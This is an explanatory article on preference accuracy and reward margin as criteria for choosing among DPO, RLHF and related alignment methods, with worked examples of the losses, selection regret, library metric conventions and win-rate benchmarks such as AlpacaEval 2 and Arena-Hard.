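# Preference accuracy and reward margin as criteria for choosing alignment methods

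## Preference training and the choice it leaves open

Preference accuracy and reward margin are two statistics that developers compute when they train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the better response the higher score. Reward margin is the average gap between the two scores. Both take very little computation, and developers use them to decide which training method, settings or saved copy of a model to keep. However, developers ultimately want a model that writes good responses of its own, and neither statistic uses any responses written by the trained model.

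### From a language model to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For any prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers who train the model on preferences call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Whole-response probabilities are tiny, so researchers use their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −69 nats. Each extra token adds a negative term, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

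After pretraining on web text, a model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then ran on into Florida's governor, an online gambling law and calendar trivia. Supervised fine-tuning corrects much of this by adjusting the model to raise the log-probability of good example responses that developers have collected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

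Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of what to write but none of what to avoid. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model only on the better responses from a dialogue dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of both the better and the worse responses. Both rose together, and some of the worse responses ended up more likely than the better ones.

Comparisons supply the missing signal. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, of which a person or an AI judge has marked one as preferred (the chosen response, $y_w$) and the other as not (the rejected response, $y_l$). Such labels are noisy: the labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The usual way to turn noisy comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a number $r$, its reward, and makes the probability of preferring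 one response depend on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

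### Two routes to a trained policy

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, so that its numbers fit the preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. The policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy towards responses that score well. The objective is

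$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

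A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use KL divergence from the starting policy to measure how much a policy has been optimised. On all four of their datasets, the quality of the policy's responses first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The fall is over-optimisation, in which training keeps improving the signal it optimises while true quality declines.

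The newer route does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), began from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known solution. For any reward, the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

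$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry model produces the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

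Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with trainable weights $\theta$, and $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function as before. The implicit reward $s_\theta$ of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues include the factor $\beta$ in it, which changes the scale but never the order of two responses. Minimising the loss raises the implicit reward of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and pairs in the wrong order have the largest effect on the weights.

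Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −120 nats under the policy and −125 under the reference model, and the rejected response has −90 and −92. The implicit rewards are 5 and 2, so the margin is 3 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.55$, down from 0.69, where every pair starts because the policy is initially identical to the reference model. The policy now ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, but it is still far more likely to generate the rejected response than the chosen one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, therefore separately measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the policy's own log-probabilities put in the right order.

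The DPO loss has no separate KL term. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the constraint holds only at the loss's optimum and does not restrain the policy on the way there. Much of the later work changes how the loss limits the policy, or what data it needs:

- Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, because under DPO a pair with unanimous labels calls for an infinite margin whatever the value of $\beta$.
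- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learns from single responses that carry the label desirable or undesirable, with no pairing.
- ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, folds preference training into supervised fine-tuning by adding a penalty based on the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and needs no reference model.

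Developers usually run DPO and related methods offline, on a fixed set of responses that a model or person wrote earlier. PPO is an online method, which means it trains on new responses that the policy writes as it changes. Online and offline training can use the same loss. Tang and colleagues, for example, trained with the IPO loss both on responses from a dataset and on responses from the current policy, with the same hyperparameters available to each. According to Lambert, DPO-style methods tend to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons, but developers still use them extensively because they are simple and quick to iterate on.

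### Four decisions, and a cheap way to make them

A team with preference pairs and a reference model still has to choose a training method, a reward model if the method needs one, hyperparameters, and the checkpoint to keep.

Training code saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. The best checkpoint is not always the last one or the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out data. During supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving with further passes. They chose their model by its reward model score instead.

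Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer fixes before training, most importantly the learning rate (the size of each update) and $\beta$. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with a range of combinations of these two settings. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations ended about 295 points apart on the Elo rating scale, so the best would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons with the worst. The whole gain from DPO over the supervised fine-tuned model was 176 points, and the worst combinations finished below that starting model.

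Choosing a method is hard to separate from tuning it. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, but Meng and colleagues also found tuning crucial for every offline method they tried, so a win over a badly tuned rival is weak evidence. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no loss in the family they studied, which includes DPO and KTO, is best in every setting. The reward models trained by Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time. Developers commonly compare reward models by this kind of accuracy, although RLHF uses the reward model to steer a policy.

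Three learning rates, three values of $\beta$, four methods and five checkpoints per run make 180 candidate models. An external measure scores text the model itself generates, so each candidate must answer hundreds of prompts and a judge must read the answers. Chen and colleagues call human win rate (the share of prompts on which people prefer the model's response to a baseline's) the gold standard, but a costly one. Using another language model as the judge costs less but has its own biases.

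Preference accuracy, reward margin and validation loss are internal measures that need only the log-probabilities of existing responses, so there is no text to generate and no judge to pay. The same checkpoint and pairs give the same number every time, though a different set of held-out pairs would give a somewhat different one. Training code often reports these numbers already, as the companion code to Lambert's book does for loss, accuracy and margins during a DPO run. Lambert advises checking that the margin moves the right way without the model's generated samples collapsing, which uses the margin to check that training works. Choosing among 180 candidates by their margins is a much more demanding use.

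### What a reliable criterion has to do

A developer who selects by an internal measure keeps one candidate and discards the rest. What counts is how good the kept candidate is compared with the best one available, and the shortfall is the selection regret. In the normalised form that Mahadik and colleagues use, if $q_i$ is the external score of candidate $i$,

$$\text{regret}(i) = \frac{\max_j q_j - q_i}{\max_j q_j - \min_j q_j}$$

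so that 0 means the best candidate and 1 the worst. Low regret is a stronger demand than a positive correlation between the internal and the external measure. Take six checkpoints from an imaginary run:

| Checkpoint | Preference accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 20% |
| 2 | 61% | 30% |
| 3 | 64% | 38% |
| 4 | 66% | 42% |
| 5 | 68% | 40% |
| 6 | 69% | 25% |

Accuracy and win rate rise together for most of the run, and their rank correlation is 0.37. But a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy will choose checkpoint 6, with a regret of (42 − 25)/(42 − 20), or 0.77. The correlation comes from the early checkpoints, which are easy to order, while selection depends on which checkpoint ranks first. Conversely, a measure that ranked checkpoint 4 first and the other five in reverse order of win rate would have a rank correlation of −0.14 and a regret of zero.

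Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss can correlate with chat benchmark scores and still be a poor way to choose a setting. Among their models with 1.7 billion parameters, lower loss went with better scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.50. But the setting with the lowest loss was not close to the best one at any of the five model sizes. Its regret on those benchmarks, averaged over the sizes, was 0.62, no better than expected from picking at random among evenly spread candidates.

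Normalised regret does not show how far apart the candidates are. A regret of 0.5 hardly matters when all the candidates are within a point or two of one another, but it matters a great deal when they span 295 Elo points. Regret also depends on which external score is used to calculate it. At 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues' best learning rate for chat quality was a fifth of the best one for a set of fixed-answer tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. A developer cannot calculate regret until they have decided which of the two the model is for.

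## Computing preference accuracy and reward margin

Every internal measure starts from four numbers for each preference pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model. To get them, a developer runs each model over the prompt followed by each response and sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens only. Hugging Face's *Training customization*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, has sample code for this. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities have to be computed only once. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the training code of the Allen Institute for AI, recommends saving them at the start and then removing the reference model from memory.

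Developers combine the four numbers in different ways, and three of the results go by the name "accuracy".

### Three accuracies and their margins

The three accuracies differ only in the score used to compare the two responses.

| Measure | Score of a response $y$ | Needs the reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit-reward accuracy | $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ | Yes |
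| Ranking accuracy | $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | No |
| Per-token ranking accuracy | $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\lvert y\rvert$, where $\lvert y\rvert$ is the number of tokens | No |

Each score also has a matching margin. For a single pair the implicit-reward margin can be rearranged as

$$s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{raw margin of the policy}} - \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{raw margin of the reference model}}$$

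The implicit-reward margin is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities, whatever the gap's initial value. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which the gap has widened at all. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO training in successive stages, uses the more exact names "DPO-relative reward margin" and "relative preference accuracy".

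Before training, every implicit-reward margin is zero, so every pair is a tie. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* gives ties half credit, so an untrained policy scores 50%. The sample code in the *Cookbook* from Fireworks AI, which sells model training and hosting, counts a pair as correct only if its margin is above zero, so an untrained policy scores 0%.

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit-reward accuracy, because users get responses sampled from the policy, not from the ratio of the policy to the reference model. However, they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They are also cautious about the per-token version, which corrects for length. Nobody knows how to sample responses from length-normalised probabilities, so this version may not correspond to anything the model does.

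### A worked pair

Take a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 60, with these log-probabilities in nats:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −90 | −30 |
| Log-probability, policy | −130 | −125 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | −10 | −35 | +25 |
| Log-probability per token, policy | −1.30 | −2.08 | +0.78 |

The policy gets this pair right by implicit reward, with a margin of 25 nats. It gets the pair wrong by ranking accuracy, since −130 is below −125, but right when the log-probabilities are compared per token.

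Training has made both responses less likely. The chosen one has lost 10 nats, so the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to produce it than the reference model is. The margin is positive only because the rejected response lost more. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. A falling chosen log-probability does not prove that the policy has got worse. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, from Apple, reports that generation quality can improve while chosen responses become less likely, and traces much of the change in likelihood to a small set of outlier tokens.

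Under the reference model, the chosen response already had the higher per-token score (−1.20 against −1.50), so this pair counted as correct before training. Training increased the per-token margin from 0.30 to 0.78, but this did not change the accuracy.

### How accuracy and margin relate to validation loss

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on $\beta$ times its implicit-reward margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the worked pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(2.5) \approx 0.08$, down from 0.69 at the start. A pair counts as correct by implicit reward exactly when its loss is below 0.69, but the averages over a validation set need not move together. Suppose that at an early checkpoint six pairs out of ten have a margin of +5 nats and four have −5, and that at a later checkpoint seven have +40 and three have −40:

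| Checkpoint | Implicit-reward accuracy | Mean margin | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | +1 nat | 0.67 |
| Late | 70% | +16 nats | 1.22 |

Accuracy and margin have both improved, but the loss is now much worse than an untrained model's. The loss on a pair in the wrong order grows roughly in proportion to the size of the error, while the loss on a correct pair cannot fall below zero. Three confident mistakes therefore outweigh seven confident successes. Accuracy does not measure the size of a mistake, and in the mean margin a large success can cancel a large mistake.

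How low the DPO loss must be for a policy to rank a pair correctly depends on the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking is correct if and only if the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. In the worked pair, $c$ is 30, so the loss would have to fall to about 0.05, and 0.08 is not low enough. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, they show that any loss up to 0.6 guarantees a correct ranking. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses the term negative target margin for the case where the reference model favours the rejected response, and DPO can then reach a low loss with a policy that still favours that response.

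A different loss, SimPO, uses the per-token margin. As written in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), SimPO multiplies this margin by its own $\beta$, subtracts a required lead $\gamma$, and applies the same $-\log\sigma$ to the result. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the SimPO loss for the worked pair is about 0.30.

### What training libraries log

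DPO libraries usually log an accuracy and a margin by default. The metrics have similar names across libraries, but the margins are on different scales.

| Library | Accuracy | Margin | Scale of the logged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (TRL) | `rewards/accuracies` | `rewards/margins` | Multiplied by $\beta$ |
| Ai2 | `rewards/accuracy` | `rewards/margin` | Default loss is length-normalised |
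| Fireworks AI | `accuracy` | `margin` | Nats, without $\beta$ |

For the worked pair with $\beta = 0.1$, TRL would log a margin of 2.5 and the Fireworks code would log 25. Dividing each implicit reward by the length of its response, as a length-normalised loss does, gives −0.10 for the chosen response and −0.58 for the rejected one, a margin of 0.48 before scaling by $\beta$.

Scales can differ even within one log. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, for the company's Tinker training service, shows sample output in which the average chosen reward is 0.0536 and the average rejected reward is 0.0322. The difference is 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of that, and $\beta$ in the guide's example is 0.1. The logged loss of 0.684 requires the average value inside the sigmoid to be at least 0.019, so the rewards seem to include $\beta$ already and the margin seems to include it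 twice.

All of these libraries use the implicit reward to compute the accuracy they log, and none lists ranking accuracy among its default metrics. TRL and Ai2's code log the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses. Subtracting the rejected average from the chosen average gives a raw margin, but ranking accuracy can't be computed from averages because it requires comparing the two responses in each pair. The *DPOMetric* in Twinkle, another training library, also reports the reference model's log-probabilities for both responses, which makes it possible to separate what the policy learned from what it started with.

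The guides also differ in what they infer from a rising margin. Fireworks AI advises developers to monitor the margin because an increase indicates that the policy is learning preferences, which is close to true by definition. An earlier version of Hugging Face's guide went further by taking an increasing margin to mean that the model was "generating better responses over time", a sentence the newer quick-start guide omits. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes how developers can choose the validation metric that checkpointing tracks, and uses validation loss as its example.

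### Why margins from different methods do not compare

Researchers sometimes compare methods on these numbers alone. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes an alternative to DPO, compares the two methods on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using a model of 410 million parameters and three random seeds. It reports pair accuracy, mean margin and AUC, which here measures how well the scores separate all chosen responses from all rejected ones, across prompts. AUC is the least reliable of the three because the constant $Z(x)$ cancels within a pair but not between prompts, so the pooled scores have no common zero.

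Mean margins from different methods share a zero point but not a scale, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Dividing out $\beta$ does not make them comparable, because $\beta$ also determines how far training pushes the policy. A policy trained with $\beta = 0.01$ needs a margin of 250 nats to reach the loss that the worked pair reaches with 25. The scale also depends on the loss, since IPO pulls the margin towards a fixed target while DPO keeps rewarding a larger one. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range of $\beta$ for DPO, and PyTorch gives 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, whose per-token scores are far smaller. After scaling, the worked pair has a margin of 2.5 under DPO and 1.57 under SimPO (with $\beta = 2$). The policy is the same in both cases, so the larger number is not evidence that DPO is better.

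Whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens matters just as much, and it is often one setting among many. NVIDIA's guide describes a switch for it in NeMo RL, and Hugging Face notes that TRL averages for IPO but sums for DPO. With summed scores, a policy that favours the chosen response by 0.1 nats per token has a margin of 5 nats on a pair of 50-token responses and 50 nats on a pair of 500-token ones, so long responses dominate the mean. Summing also distorts ranking accuracy when lengths differ, because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their log-probability. Changing only the scoring rule, from raw log-probability to log-probability per token, raised the accuracy of four released models that Chen and colleagues tested from 40–42% to 53–54%.

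SimPO and ORPO train without a reference model, so their logs contain no DPO-style implicit reward. A developer can still calculate one afterwards by subtracting the log-probabilities of the supervised fine-tuned model that every candidate started from. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* likewise measures each of several successive rounds of DPO against one fixed base model. If each round were measured against the one before, the margin would restart from zero every time. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, notes that this scoring requires both the trained policy and its matching reference model, so it may be impossible for a model downloaded without its predecessor.

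When two policies share a reference model, its log-probabilities cancel from the difference between their mean margins, so the difference is the same for raw and implicit-reward margins measured in nats. But which policy has the higher accuracy can depend on whether the developer computes raw or implicit-reward accuracy.

A mean also doesn't show which pairs changed. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* therefore sorts the evaluation pairs by their margin after the first training stage, splits them into four equal groups, and reports the change in each. This shows whether a mean rose because easy pairs became easier or because hard pairs improved.

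### Noisy labels and the right size for a margin

If a fifth of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect scorer gets 80%. Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between scorers. If the labelling errors are independent of the scorers' errors, a scorer that judges 90% of pairs correctly will get 74% on this test set and one that judges 80% correctly will get 68%, so a real lead of 10 points appears as 6.

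Noise on this scale is plausible. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in popular preference datasets 20–30% of pairs violate reward coherence, meaning that the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. Some of those labels may be correct, because reward models also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5. A policy would lose credit on that pair for preferring the correct answer.

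Disagreement between people has a further consequence for the margin, which is that bigger is not always better. Chen and colleagues derive what a perfectly trained DPO or RLHF policy would do if a proportion $\alpha$ of raters preferred the chosen response. Its implicit-reward margin would be

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the worked pair's margin of 25 nats is right if about 92% of raters would prefer the chosen response. If only 73% would, the right margin is about 10 nats, and 25 is too large. The formula also limits ranking accuracy. The reference model favours the rejected response by 30 nats, so even a perfectly trained policy would rank this pair correctly only if more than 95% of raters preferred the chosen response.

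Some losses account for wrong labels. PyTorch's DPO loss, for example, has a label-smoothing setting for the assumed probability that a label is wrong. With this set to 10% and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of 22 nats and rises beyond that, so its validation loss is not comparable with that of an unsmoothed run.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested whether margins track preference strength by correlating the implicit-reward margins of DPO variants with the differences between UltraFeedback's quality scores. For a 3-billion-parameter model, a variant with a fixed margin had an accuracy of 71.2% and a Pearson correlation of 0.29, while a variant trained with the true score differences had 71.9% and 0.34. The study's own method uses labels for which of two preferences is stronger. One version of it beat the nearest baseline's accuracy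 by about 8 points. Another had lower accuracy but higher correlations, because it did better on strong preferences and worse on weak ones, so choosing by accuracy would select a different version than choosing by correlation.

### Whether the pairs are really held out

TRL records its reward metrics during both training and evaluation, but the evaluation dataset is optional. Without one, the logged accuracy is measured on pairs that the model is training on. Even with a separate test file, test data can leak into training. Datasets such as UltraFeedback have several responses to each prompt, so splitting at random by pair can put the same prompt, and even the same response, in both the training and test sets. Splitting by prompt avoids this. Test data can also leak through supervised fine-tuning, because some teams fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses of the same preference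 dataset. If the test pairs were included, the reference model has already been trained on their chosen responses.

The best accuracy among 180 candidates is partly luck, so a developer who wants an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy needs pairs that weren't used to choose it. Estimates are also less precise with fewer pairs. Near 70%, an accuracy measured on 425 pairs has a standard error of about 2.2 points, although candidates scored on the same pairs share much of that error.

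Accuracy on pairs from the training distribution may also overstate a policy's accuracy on other preferences. On *RMGAP*, which tests scorers on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Ai2's Tulu 3 8B DPO model was higher for the right response in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a dedicated reward model, reached 70.0%.

### The case for reporting the margin

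*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) changes DPO by letting $\beta$ vary from pair to pair according to a learned distribution, on the grounds that people hold some preferences more strongly than others. The paper measures win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It also reports the margin, which is the policy's raw log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, because win rate varies with the judge and with how the model samples its responses, while the margin is deterministic and comes directly from human labels.

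Win rates for the same methods can differ within a single paper. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from more than 1,500 people, the main results list win rates of 51.1% for plain DPO and 62.3% for one version of MixDPO. The fuller results in the appendix list 58.7% and 64.0%. MixDPO's lead is therefore 11.2 points in the main results and 5.3 points in the appendix.

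With human labels, we can also check whose preferences a policy has learned. PRISM records its annotators' age, gender, education and employment, and Imai and colleagues averaged the margin within each group. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, less common education groups tended to have smaller margins than the overall average, which common groups dominate. A win rate from a single judge model can't be broken down this way because it involves no annotators.

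Using raw log-probability matters less here than it would elsewhere. Imai and colleagues mostly report gains over DPO, and subtracting the reference doesn't change one policy's lead over another that shares its starting model. They also capped sequences at 128 tokens, which limits the effect of length.

They accept that the margin does not capture the quality of generated text, and that likelihoods cannot fully substitute for human judgements of it. On PRISM, the version of MixDPO with the 11.2-point lead also had larger margins than DPO, so the two measures agreed. On Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the same version's win rate with the Pythia model was 58.2%, against 69.3% for DPO. The methods' margins were compared on PRISM, so that comparison does not show whether the margin would have given any warning of this lower win rate.

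## Measuring the quality of generated text

The judge in an external measure may be a person, another language model or a short program. The score depends on the prompts, on the judge and on whatever the judge compares the responses with, so two win rates are comparable only if all three match.

### Votes from people, and Elo scores

The best-known source of human judgments is the public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site picks the two models, hides their names until after the vote and offers four choices: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of more than 3 million votes.

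The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Elo ratings are the Bradley–Terry model in other units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate. Ratings can be adjusted after every vote, in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results, or fitted to all the votes at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the two methods are equivalent at convergence. Either way, the model puts preferences on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it predicts that they prefer A to C 78% of the time, but their actual preferences may differ.

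*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that live voting costs too much for everyday development. Voters' standards have also risen over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, so an unchanged model can get harsher verdicts later.

### Four automatic tests

Most papers on preference training use a language model to judge the generated text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) supports this practice by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from Arena visitors. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

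| Test | What is compared | Judge | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | The policy's response with GPT-4 Turbo's | GPT-4 Turbo | 805 |
| Arena-Hard | The policy's response with that of an older GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | 500, each judged in both orders |
| MT-Bench | Nothing; each response gets a score from 1 to 10 | GPT-4 | 80, each with a follow-up |
| IFEval | The response with rules stated in the prompt | A program | 541 |

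In AlpacaEval 2, the judge returns a probability that the policy's response is the better one, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 instructions. Response length used to distort the win rate badly. When Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed responses with its ordinary ones, the win rate was 22.9% for the concise responses and 64.3% for the detailed ones.

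Their remedy is to fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on each model $m$:

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{std}(\Delta\text{len})} + \psi_m \gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's quality, $\Delta\text{len}$ is its response length minus the baseline's, $\phi_m$ is the effect of that difference on the verdict, and $\psi_m\gamma_x$ adjusts for how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Setting the middle term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if both responses were equally long. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

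Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, grouped 200,000 Arena prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate their quality and took two prompts from each of 250 good groups. The judge writes its own answer first, then rates the two responses on a five-point scale. It rates each pair twice, with the order swapped, which makes 1,000 judgements per model.

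Li and colleagues also measured how often each benchmark separates two models, meaning that the models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 well-known models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. MT-Bench is therefore a poor choice for ranking similar candidates. The other two figures also overstate how well those benchmarks separate similar candidates, because the 20 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, and checkpoints from one training run are much closer together.

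Li and colleagues put the cost of judging one model on Arena-Hard at $20. At that price, judging all 180 candidates from the earlier example would cost $3,600, plus the cost of generating the responses. That is a real expense, but a company could afford it.

IFEval scores responses with a program instead of a judge model. Its prompts, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words or three mentions of a keyword. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the test gives four accuracies, because it can count whole prompts or single instructions and apply the rules strictly or loosely. The results are easy to reproduce, but a nonsensical response can pass if it follows the instructions.

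Win rates from different tests are not on the same scale. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports headline win rates of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard, even though Arena-Hard uses the weaker baseline model.

### The argument that only win rate will do

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. They describe a preference environment as a distribution of prompts and, for any two responses to a prompt, the probability that the judge prefers one to the other. An evaluation takes the environment, the policy and a competitor (the anchor) and returns a number. They require every evaluation to meet two conditions.

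The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the policy and the anchor each have one fixed response. The score must then be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response.

The second, prevalence-consistency, requires a mixture's score to be the weighted average of its components' scores. If a policy behaves like policy 1 on 30% of occasions and like policy 2 on the rest, its score must be 0.3 times policy 1's score plus 0.7 times policy 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of anchors.

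Any policy is a mixture of single responses. Prevalence-consistency therefore reduces every score to a weighted average of simple cases, and preference-consistency settles each of those. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\text{anchor}}\big[h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

which is the ordinary win rate when $h$ leaves the probability unchanged.

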